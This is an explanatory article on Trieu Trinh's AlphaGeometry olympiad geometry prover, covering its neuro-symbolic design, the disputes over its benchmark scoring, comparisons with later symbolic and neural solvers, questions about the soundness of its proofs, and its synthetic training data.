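# Trieu Trinh on neuro-symbolic reasoning and AI progress in mathematics

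## Who is Trieu Trinh, and what did Trinh announce in January 2024?

Trieu H. Trinh (Trịnh Hoàng Triều in Vietnamese) is a Vietnamese computer scientist and the first author of the paper on AlphaGeometry, a program that proves plane geometry theorems at the level of school mathematics olympiads. Trinh built it with four colleagues at New York University and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and Nature published their paper on 17 January 2024. The program combines a neural network with a rule-based prover, a design called neuro-symbolic, and the team trained it on examples generated by a computer instead of by human mathematicians.

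### From thesis topic to first olympiad problem

Trinh was in the computer science class of 2013 at VNUHCM-University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City. According to the university, Trinh first joined Google in July 2017, at age 22, as part of its AI research programme. Trinh then did a doctorate at New York University. NYU's short news notice, *AlphaGeometry*, describes the AlphaGeometry program as Trinh's doctoral project and names He He as the adviser.

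The idea goes back to 2019, when Trinh needed a thesis topic. Doan (2024), in *Vietnamese scientists build Olympian AI math model*, an interview piece for the news site VnExpress, quotes Trinh on having loved geometry at school while being "not good enough to participate in national exams". Trinh decided to start with a model that could solve simple problems and go on from there. (The university's page has the same recollection in rather different English, so both are probably translations from Vietnamese, and not much should hang on the exact wording.)

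Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry* reports that Trinh was a resident at Google from 2021 to 2023. Doan reports that by July 2022, roughly the tenth version of the program had solved its first problems, and that three months later it solved one from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The first olympiad solution therefore came in about October 2022, three years after the idea and fifteen months before the announcement.

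### The contest and the parts of the program

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each contestant writes full proofs for six problems, and graders mark each proof from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42 points. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, number theory and geometry, and usually two of the six are geometry.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT runs on a very large one trained on human writing, while AlphaGeometry uses a small one trained only on geometric statements in a special notation.

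A symbolic deduction engine is a program that derives new statements from given ones using fixed rules that people wrote. One of AlphaGeometry's rules is roughly that if E is the midpoint of AB and F is the midpoint of AC, then EF is parallel to BC. The engine applies every rule that fits the diagram, adds the results to its known facts, and repeats until it derives the statement to be proved or finds no new facts.

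AlphaGeometry's deduction engine often runs out of deductions because many proofs need a point, line or circle that is not in the original problem. Such an addition is called an auxiliary construction. For example, in a triangle ABC where AB and AC are equal, one can prove that the angles at B and C are equal by adding the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. There are infinitely many points one could add, and most are useless. AlphaGeometry uses its language model to propose additions and its engine to make the deductions.

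### The result

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022, a set they called IMO-AG-30. AlphaGeometry solved 25. The best earlier program solved 10, and the average human gold medallist scored 25.9 on the team's scale.

AlphaGeometry can't process English, so Trinh rewrote each test problem in its notation by hand. The notation can't express inequalities, such as one angle being smaller than another, or problems that mix geometry with counting. Trinh and colleagues set the counting problems aside and found that 75% of the remaining geometry problems could be written in the notation. Those problems make up the thirty-item test set.

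The team also held the program to the contest's time limit. It ran the searches on four GPUs and a pool of 10,000 CPUs shared across all thirty problems, then calculated how much parallel hardware each problem would need to finish in time.

On the same day, Google DeepMind published a post, *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024), which Trinh signed with Thang Luong, a senior colleague on the project. They begin by saying that the program works "at a level approaching a human Olympiad gold-medalist". They add that AlphaGeometry was the first AI model able to pass the bronze-medal threshold at an IMO, which it could do on geometry alone for the 2000 and 2015 contests.

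### Trinh's public statements

Trinh has made few solo public statements, and some of the most striking lines about AlphaGeometry came from colleagues. Luong told Doan that the program "can generate answers out of nothing". Quoc Le, another co-author, called its olympiad score "unimaginable". Le was then at Google DeepMind and left in August 2026 to help launch a startup (Fortune, 2026). Doan's article quotes Trinh directly only once, on school geometry. It also paraphrases Trinh as saying that the system makes good training data without human examples and could serve as a guide for high-school students. The article attributes to unnamed "researchers" the hope that later versions might help people with the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award.

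The New York Times also spoke to Trinh, and the technology site Singularity Hub repeated a remark from that conversation about "a big breakthrough".

The Nature paper has five authors and the DeepMind post has two, so a sentence from either is Trinh's view only in the sense that Trinh signed it. Trinh's 2024 talks add little. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024) was a seminar at Harvard on 20 March, and *AlphaGeometry* (2024) was a talk on 5 July at VinAI, a Vietnamese AI company. Both published abstracts are identical to the Nature paper's. The VinAI page adds that Trinh wants to build computers that speed up scientific and technological progress. Trinh returned to Ho Chi Minh City for a third talk, on 23 July, at a summer school, which VNUHCM-University of Science (2024) advertised by saying that AlphaGeometry had "even surpassed" some gold medallists.

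The last two items on the list are an explainer video by Trinh and a post Trinh wrote on an internet forum. The post is short and hastily typed. It is also the most candid item, because Trinh was answering people who had gone through the test set problem by problem.

### Is 25 against 25.9 a fair comparison?

Human contestants get marks from 0 to 7 on each problem, while the machine either proves the statement or doesn't. To put both on one chart, Trinh and colleagues divided the human marks by seven, so a contestant with 4 points counted as having solved 0.57 of a problem. The gold medallists' total of 25.9 over thirty problems means that they averaged about six points out of seven. The DeepMind post presents 25.9 as the number of problems they fully solved, but the figure includes partial credit. The conversion can understate the machine's performance, since a nearly finished proof earns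 it nothing, or overstate it, since a proof with a gap that a human grader would penalise still counts as a whole problem.

The paper and its chart both cautioned that the comparison was approximate, because people read the problems in ordinary language while the program received a narrow translation, and because the real contest covers much more than classical geometry.

The mathematician Floris van Doorn opened the thread *AlphaGeometry* (2024) in the Lean community's online chat on the day of the announcement. Lean is a programming language and proof checker that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical proof, and its users tend to be strict about what counts as a proof. Within hours Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who had seen the paper early, posted a recount, calling the result "more like 21/32" but still impressive.

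Macbeth had concerns about four of the 25 solved problems. Problem 4 of 2003 and Problem 5 of 2004 require a proof that one statement holds if and only if another does, but the translated versions kept only one direction. Problem 5 of 2005 requires a proof that an object exists, and the translation gave the program that object. Problem 1 of 2008 has two parts, and the program got credit for the full problem after solving one. Macbeth also named five problems that seemed possible to express in AlphaGeometry's notation but were missing from the test: Problem 1 of 2005, Problem 2 of 2007, Problem 3 of 2013, Problem 3 of 2014 and Problem 6 of 2018.

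Taking four from 25 gives 21, but adding five to 30 gives 35, not 32, and Macbeth didn't explain the difference. Part of it may be that the test set splits some IMO problems into two items, so its 30 items represent fewer than 30 problems. Either way, the success rate falls from 83% to between 60% and 66%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the old human figure. Three of the five missing problems were third or sixth on the exam, where the IMO usually puts its hardest questions, so the gold medallists' average would very likely have dropped too.

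Macbeth's summary was that the program would generally solve the easy geometry problem on an IMO paper. That seems a little harsh, because the 25 problems AlphaGeometry solved include Problem 6 of 2000, Problem 3 of 2015 and Problem 6 of 2019, which human contestants found the hardest of the 25.

Joseph Myers, who had written out an IMO geometry problem in Lean, raised a more technical complaint about Problem 2 of 2002. The problem asks for a proof that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle, the centre of the circle that fits inside it and touches all three sides. A triangle also has three excentres, which are centres of circles lying outside it that touch one side and the extensions of the other two. The original problem states that a particular angle is less than 120 degrees, and this condition makes the point the incentre rather than an excentre. Myers noted that an IMO contestant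 who never used the condition could get at most 6 of the 7 points. He found no trace of it in AlphaGeometry's version of the problem or in its proof. Under the rule the team used to score people, such an answer counts as 0.86 of a problem, but the team counted AlphaGeometry's as 1.

Trinh replied in van Doorn's thread on 18 January, the day after publication, and mostly accepted the objection. Trinh explained that the engine's rules cannot express inequalities, so the translated task was to prove that the point is either an incentre or an excentre. Trinh also volunteered a second case that a team member had noticed. Problem 1 of 2004 requires a proof that a point lies between B and C, but the translated version requires only a proof that it lies on line BC.

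Trinh wrote that the implied comparison with humans was "not perfect", because the system receives a translation of each problem rather than natural language, and that a fair comparison "must adopt the AIMO convention". AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a competition whose organisers wanted programs to receive problems in the same form as contestants do, and expert graders to mark the answers by IMO standards. The chart with the medallists was meant only to give an intuitive sense of where the program stood. Trinh found it unfortunate that the press had focused on this chart rather than on the table comparing AlphaGeometry with other programs, but added in brackets that this was "our own doing". The opening of the DeepMind post supports this admission. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* repeated the comparison to gold medallists, as did the abstracts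 for Trinh's later talks at Harvard and VinAI.

The reply also contains a good defence of the paper's other comparisons, which are all between programs. All the programs are tested on the same translated statements and score either 0 or 1, so a translation that makes a problem easier does so for each of them.

The bronze-medal claim also holds up better than the gold-medal comparison. It depends on the results for 2000 and 2015, and Macbeth and Myers objected to no problems from those years. Trinh and colleagues sent the solutions for both years to the coach of the United States team, evidently Evan Chen, the former gold medallist whom the DeepMind post names as an evaluator. The coach recommended full marks for both geometry problems in each year, giving a total of 14 points out of 42, which the paper gives as the medal threshold. The only remaining objection is one Trinh had already granted,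 that a person had translated the problems first.

Julien Narboux, another forum participant, asked Trinh how the program deals with degenerate cases. For example, the midpoint rule quoted earlier is false if B and C are the same point. The thread contains no answer from Trinh. Mirek Olšák, whose own geometry software was one of the models for AlphaGeometry, gave the likely answer, which is that the program checks such facts numerically on a drawn diagram and doesn't prove them. A student would often lose no points for omitting such a proof, because the facts are obvious from the picture. But Myers cited Problem 6 of 2023, where contestants could lose points for leaving out this sort of step. Myers proposed that anyone who builds such a test publish detailed notes on how each problem was changed in translation.

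A year later, Trinh and a larger team that now included Olšák published *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They counted every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, whether or not the notation could express it, which avoids the dispute over which problems to include. The original AlphaGeometry solved 54% of these problems, and its notation could express 66% of them. The team also called the need to translate problems by hand "a major weakness" of AlphaGeometry and similar systems. In AlphaGeometry2's proofs, they wrote out the diagram checks as explicit steps, such as confirming that two points are distinct.

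## What did Trinh claim for joining a language model to a symbolic engine?

In Google DeepMind's (2024) post accompanying the paper, Trinh and Luong compared AlphaGeometry to "thinking, fast and slow", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase for quick intuition and careful reasoning. The language model supplies fast, "intuitive" ideas, and the symbolic engine supplies "more deliberate, rational decision-making". They wrote that a language model spots patterns well and can quickly guess which construction might help, but often can't reason rigorously or explain itself. An engine that follows explicit rules can do both, though it is slow and inflexible on large problems. A year later, Chervonyi and colleagues, including Trinh, still described the model as "creative" and the engine as reliable.

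In the explainer video, Trinh said that a hard problem needs one or more "rabbits", surprising additions that turn it into a mechanical exercise. If the mechanical solver still fails, he said, one can always ask for more rabbits.

This account could be wrong in two ways. A method that uses less computation might make suggestions as good as the language model's, or the engine's deductions might be less rigorous than Trinh and Luong implied. Other researchers have since found evidence on both points.

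### How the loop runs

The symbolic engine, which runs first, has two parts. The older part is a deductive database (DD) of 75 geometric rules. The other, algebraic reasoning (AR), handles long chains of equal angles, ratios and distances. AR treats the direction of each line as an unknown number, so two equal angles become an equation between differences of directions. It takes logarithms of lengths to turn equal ratios into equations of the same kind. It then uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, to look for unstated equalities.

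For example, suppose that a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. The first equation means that b is halfway between a and c, and the second means that d is too, so AR deduces that b = d. DD and AR pass their results to each other until neither finds anything new, which usually takes seconds and at most a few minutes.

If the engine still hasn't proved the goal, the program runs the language model, which is tiny by current standards, with 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. The model takes as input the problem, the goal and any points added so far, and outputs one more construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The engine then runs again on the larger diagram.

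Most suggestions don't lead to a proof, so AlphaGeometry uses beam search, a method that follows many partial attempts at once and drops the weakest. For each attempt, the model writes 32 possible additions. If the engine can't finish the proof from any of them, the program keeps the 512 attempts with the best scores and repeats the process, for up to 16 rounds in all. A full round can test 512 × 32 = 16,384 diagrams. The scores come from the language model alone, so a construction doesn't score higher for bringing the engine within one step of the goal. After finding a proof, the program deletes the added points in every combination and reruns the engine to find out which ones the proof needs.

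Trinh and colleagues illustrated the loop with the isosceles triangle from the previous section, where the goal is to prove the base angles equal. The engine finds no proof at first, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine then succeeds on its second try, using the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC.

The real AlphaGeometry program solves the same problem in one step, without adding a point. Its output, printed in *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025), goes straight from the equal sides to the equal angles, because the isosceles triangle theorem is already one of the engine's rules. The instructions for the released code, which Ecosyste.ms has copied, demonstrate the full system on a different problem, about the point where a triangle's altitudes meet.

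### How much the model adds

These are the main results from the table that Trinh wished the press had looked at, all on the thirty problems of IMO-AG-30:

| Method | Source of added points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | GPT-4, as part of a proof in prose | 0 |
| DD | none | 7 |
| DD + human-designed heuristics | hand-written rules | 9 |
| Wu's method | none (algebra with coordinates) | 10 |
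| DD + AR | none | 14 |
| DD + AR + GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 15 |
| DD + AR + human-designed heuristics | hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | language model trained for the task | 25 |

GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, often made errors of grammar and geometry when writing whole proofs. That fits what Trinh and Luong wrote about language models and rigour, at least for the models of that time. Combined with the symbolic engine, GPT-4 solved only 15 problems, one more than the engine solved alone. A general-purpose model evidently lacked the right kind of intuition, which the team's specially trained model had.

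The size of the trained model's contribution depends on what it is compared with. Adding AR to DD doubled the score from 7 to 14, and adding the model raised it to 25, a gain of 11. But hand-written heuristics reached 18 on the same engine, so the model's advantage over them was only 7, the same as the gain from AR. One of these heuristics applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. The team gave the heuristics a fair test, with 250 parallel workers trying different sets of constructions for an hour and a half.

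On a larger test of 231 problems, including textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and famous theorems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the heuristics 92.2%. In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) took these figures as a sign that the engine matters more than the model. The model's lead over the heuristics is about 23 percentage points on the olympiad problems but only 6.5 on the larger set, which they considered more representative.

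That argument is weaker than it looks, because the baseline already solves 92% of the problems, which leaves little room for a lead. The heuristics missed 18 of the 231 problems and AlphaGeometry missed 3. A better reason to distrust the larger test is that Trinh and colleagues found nearly 20 of its problems in their model's training data, and the model leads by only 15. These may well be easy theorems that every solver can prove, but the olympiad set is still cleaner evidence because none of its problems turned up in the training data.

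Stronger support for Sicca and colleagues' view comes from their own engine, a rebuilt version of DD + AR. They tested the original with small exercises and found gaps in its elementary knowledge. It lacked some basic facts about circles and didn't connect "M is the midpoint of AB" with the ratio of one half. Adding such facts helped their engine solve, without a language model, one of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, part of Problem 1 of 2008. Adding more advanced theorems, which they had expected to help, didn't enable it to solve any more problems.

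### Solvers without a neural network

Wu's method, which the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, had the highest earlier score in the team's table, 10. It replaces geometric reasoning with algebra by giving the points coordinates, writing the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations, and checking by a fixed procedure whether the conclusion follows.

The isosceles triangle shows how this works. With B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y), the hypothesis AB = AC becomes x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², which simplifies to c(2x − c) = 0. The tangents of the angles at B and C are y/x and y/(c − x), so the conclusion becomes y(c − 2x) = 0. Multiplying the conclusion's left side by c gives −y times the hypothesis's left side, which is zero. The conclusion therefore holds whenever c isn't zero, meaning B and C are different points. The method needs no added midpoint and makes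 the exception explicit.

Wu's method can in principle settle every problem in IMO-AG-30, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of time or memory. Trinh and colleagues gave each problem 48 hours. Julien Narboux wondered in the chat thread van Doorn started whether a more modern implementation would have scored higher, since polynomial software had improved greatly.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran the method on a laptop and solved 15 of the 30 problems, 14 of them in less than five seconds each, even though they couldn't translate four of the 30 into the software's format. They used JGEX, the same program that the AlphaGeometry team had used, so newer software doesn't explain the difference. The translations of the problems may explain it, but Sinha and colleagues don't say whether they do.

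Wu's method and DD + AR together solved 21 problems, with a limit of five minutes per problem. This cut AlphaGeometry's lead over purely symbolic methods from 7 problems to 4. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two together solved 27. But Wu's method can't give a proof that a student could follow. Readable proofs were one of Trinh's aims, and for that purpose the heuristics are still the fairer comparison.

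The heuristics have since improved a great deal. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, built HAGeo, a solver with the same kind of two-part engine but no neural network. It draws the figure with coordinates and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that pass through one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It then adds some of these points, mixed with random ones, and runs the engine, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems.

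A simpler experiment in the same paper is more damaging to the case for the model. Duan and colleagues' engine solves 15 problems without help, and adding points at random raised that by ten, to 25. By their count, AlphaGeometry's trained model also added ten, raising its engine's score from 14 to 24. They exclude one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs because they found it to be wrong.

Speed is probably the main reason random guessing can keep up with a model trained on 100 million examples. A program that can test guesses quickly doesn't need each one to be very good. On the same machine, AlphaGeometry's engine averaged 42.77 seconds per problem, and the HAGeo engine averaged 1.75 seconds.

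Duan and colleagues also assembled 409 harder problems, of which AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and HAGeo 64% with a similar number of engine runs. The comparison gave every method a single 64-core machine, with a GPU added for AlphaGeometry's language model, and to stay within the time limit AlphaGeometry could keep only 16 attempts per round instead of 512. It is a reasonable test of what someone with one computer should use, but a poor test of what the model knows, because AlphaGeometry also had to use its own slow engine. (The small beam needn't be fatal. Trinh and colleagues had found that AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the original thirty with a beam of 8.)

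*GenesisGeo* gives Trinh's design more support. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the AlphaGeometry recipe around a small open language model with 600 million parameters and trained it on 21.8 million synthetic problems. The system solved 24 of the thirty problems with one model and 26 with two. It also solved 228 of the 231 in the larger set, the same score as AlphaGeometry. So an outside team could reproduce the result with far fewer examples. They too put much of their effort into the engine, and made the one from *Newclid* 120 times faster, partly by measuring all the angles and ratios in the drawing first so that the engine would try to match its rules only to those that are equal. However, they give no score for random points on this engine, so their result can't show that the trained model was necessary.

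Systems with neural networks still score highest. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry with solving all thirty problems. But for most problems at this level, a good symbolic engine and guesses that take little compute seem to be enough. These experiments cast less doubt on Trinh's loop than on the view that its suggestions must come from learned intuition.

### Are the engine's proofs sound?

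Evan Chen, quoted in Understanding AI, found AlphaGeometry's output "impressive because it's both verifiable and clean". How verifiable it is depends on whether the engine is sound, meaning it can never derive a false statement from true ones. The engine applies its hand-written rules without proving them. Bordg (2026) points out in *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* that the engine has no formal proof of soundness, and calls this a "trust gap".

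Most of the trouble comes from the conditions attached to the rules. Many theorems hold only if certain points are distinct or not in a straight line, or if two triangles have the same orientation (their corresponding corners run the same way round). AlphaGeometry checks such conditions only by measuring its drawing, and Narboux's unanswered question about them covered more than the midpoint rule. A proof must also handle these conditions for every point the program adds, and it may have to split into separate cases. Joseph Myers said that these conditions had taken up most of his Lean proof, and that AlphaGeometry's published proofs didn't seem to contain any.

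Measuring a drawing is a fairly safe way to check that three points are not in line. If they are not in line in one randomly chosen figure, they are usually in line only in rare special figures, so a proof that relies on the measurement covers nearly every case. Measuring orientation or order is riskier. A triangle may run clockwise in half of all possible figures and anticlockwise in the other half, so a proof that depends on one direction can fail for a large share of the figures it is supposed to cover.

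Sicca and colleagues found an ambiguity in the published proof of Problem 2 of 2009. One added point is an intersection of two circles that meet at two points, and the program picks one at random without specifying which. With the other point, two steps of the written proof are false, and the engine wouldn't have found a proof. Naming the right intersection would probably repair the proof, since a proof may use any helpful point, but a reader who has only the text can't tell which one to take. They also found rules in the code that aren't in any list, and proof steps with no stated reason.

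The error that Duan and colleagues found in the proof of Problem 1 of 2020 is harder to excuse. The ninth step works only if the points M, N and E lie on one line, which no earlier step proves. Duan and colleagues removed this proof from AlphaGeometry's score.

Not every accusation has held up. In July 2025 a member of the Lean community's chat opened a thread titled *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025) and listed rules that seemed plainly false. One was that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle between PA and PB equals the angle between QA and QB. With ordinary angles this fails when P and Q are on opposite sides of AB, because the two angles then add up to 180 degrees. But AlphaGeometry measures the turn from one line to another and ignores multiples of 180 degrees, which makes the rule correct. Two days later the poster accepted having misread the notation but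 maintained the objection about orientation. *Euclean* (2026), a paper on translating geometry into Lean, still cites the thread as documentation of AlphaGeometry's soundness problems, though only the orientation objection merits the citation.

Trinh and colleagues hadn't hidden the issue. In their methods section, they attribute "human-like non-degeneracy and topological assumptions" to the family of geometry tools whose notation they used, and they leave a complete treatment to specialists in formal mathematics. They also state that each proof step is "logically and numerically verified", though a reader could easily miss how much the verification relies on numerical checks.

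It has proved difficult to have Lean check every step, which is the obvious remedy. A Lean proof must show that A and B are different points before it can use "the line AB". The *Euclean* team used a language model to translate 177,597 geometry problems into Lean. Experts checked a sample of 180 problems from a smaller competition set and found the top-ranked translation correct for 49% of them. A theorem prover trained on the large collection proved only 15.1% of its test problems. In 2025, Song and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 122 geometry problems in their own Lean library, and the best proved 27% within four attempts. *MechGeo* (2026) proves challenging geometry theorems inside Lean and can catch some wrong translations by finding counterexamples. Its developers still list automatic checking of degenerate cases, which Narboux asked Trinh about, as future work.

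## Did synthetic data remove the need for human examples?

The title of the Nature paper describes solving olympiad geometry "without human demonstrations", meaning without worked examples for a learner to copy. In their conclusion, Trinh and colleagues claim to have avoided both human-annotated proofs and human-chosen problems. Doan paraphrases a looser claim from Trinh, that the system can make high-quality data without human examples, which ChatGPT and Gemini couldn't yet do. The comparison with the chatbots may be Trinh's or Doan's.

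AlphaGeometry's data generator differs in kind from ChatGPT and Gemini, which are language models that learned from human writing. The generator consists of a random sampler and the symbolic engine, and it produces the training data before AlphaGeometry's own language model exists.

### Why examples were scarce

A prover of this kind must be trained on proofs that a computer can check, and in most of mathematics people have translated few proofs into that form. Trinh and colleagues wrote that the shortage is worse in geometry because of translation difficulties "unique to geometry". General languages such as Lean contained very little geometry. Specialized geometry languages can't express many of the proofs people write, because those proofs often use tools from outside geometry, such as complex numbers.

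In the chat thread van Doorn started, Joseph Myers called this an exaggeration. Myers thought nothing made olympiad geometry uniquely hard to encode, but fewer people had worked on encoding it because it was a large body of knowledge outside the usual university courses and research. Even so, preparing Lean for one problem, Problem 2 of 2019, took Myers about 200 separate contributions to its mathematics library. On either account, there was no large collection of proofs to train on.

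Researchers had trained provers on machine-made proofs before, but people had written most of the problems. Trinh and colleagues generated the problems as well.

### From a random diagram to a training example

The generator starts by drawing a random diagram, adding constructions one at a time from a fixed list, each chosen with equal probability. It might draw a triangle, then its incentre, then a point that makes a given angle with two earlier points. Building the diagram step by step prevents the premises from contradicting each other. The team sampled nearly a billion sets of premises this way.

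DD + AR then derives everything it can from each set and records which earlier facts each new fact came from. Any derived fact can serve as a theorem. To get its proof, a procedure called traceback works backwards from the theorem and keeps only the premises and steps the proof needs.

For each step, traceback looks for the fewest facts needed to support it. If the engine has derived a = b, b = c and c = d, but has also derived a = d by a separate, direct route, the proof of a = d should use that route instead of the chain. For algebraic steps, traceback looks for the fewest known equations that combine into the target. For example, AR can deduce b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d alone, so traceback drops a third known equation such as b − c = c − e.

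Each row of a matrix A holds the coefficients of one known equation, and the vector t holds those of the target. The program finds non-negative whole numbers xᵢ and yᵢ that minimise Σ(xᵢ + yᵢ) subject to Aᵀ(x − y) = t. The proof then adds equation i xᵢ times and subtracts it yᵢ times. For points on a common line or circle, an exact search would take too long, so the program uses a quick approximation.

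So far, the engine can find every proof by itself from the premises. The next step turns some of these proofs into training examples for auxiliary constructions.

The paper's example ends with the statement that HA is perpendicular to BC. This is the old theorem about a triangle's altitudes: if BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB, then AH is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses two extra points, D and E. Let D be the point where the line BH meets AC, and E the point where CH meets AB. For a triangle with three acute angles, the proof can go as follows:

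1. The angles ADH and AEH are right angles, so A, D, H and E lie on a circle. The angles BDC and BEC are also right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on another.
2. In the first circle, the angles EAH and EDH are equal because they stand on the same chord, EH. Since H lies on BD, the angle EDH is also the angle EDB.
3. In the second circle, the angles EDB and ECB are equal because they stand on the chord EB. So the angle BAH equals the angle BCE.
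4. The triangle BCE has a right angle at E, so the angle BCE and the triangle's angle at B add up to 90 degrees. The angle BAH and the angle at B therefore do too, which makes AH perpendicular to BC.

Traceback finds that this proof needs D and E. But the theorem mentions only H, A, B and C, and one can draw those four points without D and E. The program therefore moves D and E from the problem into the proof as auxiliary constructions. Trinh and colleagues call the moved part the "dependency difference". The resulting training example is a problem without D and E, followed by a solution that adds them, and nobody had to label the two points as useful.

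The program removes any extra points that the proof doesn't need, by the same trial and error it uses after solving a test problem. It then writes the premises, conclusion and proof as one string of text for the language model.

### How much data, and how much it helped

The generator ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced roughly 500 million examples. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million contain at least one auxiliary construction. The longest proof has 247 steps, but only about 0.05% of the examples, or some 50,000, are longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for the olympiad test.

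The team trained the model on all 100 million proofs (pretraining) and then on just the 9 million with constructions (fine-tuning). Without fine-tuning, the system's score on the thirty test problems fell from 25 to 23, and without pretraining it fell to 21. It also scored 21 when the model was trained on a fifth of the data. The engine alone solved 14, so the first fifth of the data added seven problems and the rest added only four.

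Trinh and colleagues concluded from the pretraining result that learning to predict the engine's deductions helps a model choose constructions. That makes sense, since a useful point lets the engine deduce something it couldn't before. But the model without pretraining also had only one million training steps, against the full model's eleven million, so it may just have needed more training. The difference from fine-tuning was only two problems out of thirty, which could easily be chance.

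A little training also helped AlphaGeometry2 considerably. Chervonyi and colleagues found that the engine alone solved 16 of fifty IMO problems, but with one of the system's models it solved 27 after only 250 training steps. The full system eventually solved 42. Duan and colleagues tried random points, which required no training data. The scarcity of human proofs was therefore less of an obstacle in olympiad geometry than it seemed in 2024.

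### What people still supplied

The deduction rules came from a list that Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang published in 2000. These rules also limit the data, because the generator can only record theorems that the engine can derive. Trinh and colleagues acknowledged that their engine's tools are more basic than a human contestant's and that this narrows the data. Two problems that AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve, Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023, involve advanced techniques that its engine lacks, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. Generating more random diagrams won't add these techniques to the engine, though longer proofs could in principle do without them.

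People also chose the menu of constructions, which includes ready-made steps such as taking a triangle's centroid or excentre. The team credited these steps with helping the generator rediscover well-known theorems. Another forum participant, Ning DY, noticed that AlphaGeometry's solutions seemed to use only constructions from the menu or direct combinations of them, and asked whether it had ever invented anything else. The thread contains no answer. An invention of that kind would be surprising, because every example AlphaGeometry learned from used the same menu.

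Junyan Xu, also in the thread, accepted that the model had seen no olympiad problems but suspected that existing ones had guided the design of the generator. The paper gives this some support by describing the team's diagram language as "sufficient to describe problems in IMO-AG-30". But the test set contains only problems that the language can express, so the description doesn't prove that the team designed the language around the test. Trinh told the forum of plans to analyse the training data further and try to release it, which would help settle the matter.

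None of this help is a demonstration. A student given rules and standard constructions, but no solved problems, would still have to learn when to use each construction. AlphaGeometry's model learned that from synthetic proofs, so the paper's title is accurate. Luong's remark about answers "out of nothing" goes too far, because people supplied the rules and constructions.

Trinh and colleagues used no premises from human problem sets. Kahn (2024), in *Google DeepMind AI software makes a breakthrough in solving geometry problems*, an article for Fortune, incorrectly wrote that the team took IMO questions and generated 100 million "similar, but not identical" examples from them, which would have made the title false. The team also checked the finished data for the thirty test problems and found none. They put the statements into a standard form before comparing them, which would catch a reordered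 copy but might miss the same theorem set up in a different way.

### TongGeometry and its 196 olympiad problems

A Chinese team did use olympiad problems to shape its data. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, a system from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University that both invents and solves problems. The team used statistics from 196 existing olympiad problems to guide the search for new diagrams.

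The search produced 6.7 billion problems that need auxiliary constructions, over 700 times as many as AlphaGeometry's 9 million. It ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, or about 7.5 million core-hours, close to the 7.2 million processor-hours used to generate AlphaGeometry's data. The number of problems somewhat overstates their variety, because they come from about 71 million distinct configurations, with an average of around 95 problems each.

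About 61% of the problems are symmetric, a quality that olympiad organisers value, while most of AlphaGeometry's synthetic theorems are not. The Chinese team had two strong olympiad students sort through an early batch and submitted ten problems to competitions. One became the only geometry problem in a Beijing contest, and two made the shortlist of an American one. Human examples seem useful for inventing problems that people want to solve.

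It is harder to tell whether the 196 problems whose statistics guided TongGeometry's search for training data also helped it solve problems. TongGeometry solved all 30 problems in IMO-AG-30. On a larger set of 225 olympiad problems, it solved 183 and AlphaGeometry solved 102. TongGeometry's language models added 82 problems to its engine's score on this set, while AlphaGeometry's model added 28. However, the 225 problems come from the same pool that supplied the guiding statistics. None of the 225 appears in the training data, but the search that generated the data was tuned to problems like them. TongGeometry also has a different engine, larger language models and a second model that estimates how many steps remain, so the 196 problems can't explain its whole lead over AlphaGeometry.

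Trinh and the other AlphaGeometry2 developers rejected this approach. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote that their method "strictly starts from random diagrams", which they said avoids contaminating the data with test problems and may lead to theorems beyond what people already know. They contrasted it with TongGeometry, which they said relied on human expertise and existing diagrams. *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), a newspaper report reprinted by Peking University, likewise describes the system as "drawing on" the 196 problems. By Zhang and colleagues' account, TongGeometry's search begins with a blank canvas, though it can restart from promising diagrams it has already built, and the old problems supply statistics to guide it. The other two descriptions could instead suggest that it makes variations on old problems, as Kahn wrongly wrote that AlphaGeometry did. AlphaGeometry2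 also solved all thirty problems in IMO-AG-30, so a system can reach that score without using olympiad problems as a guide.

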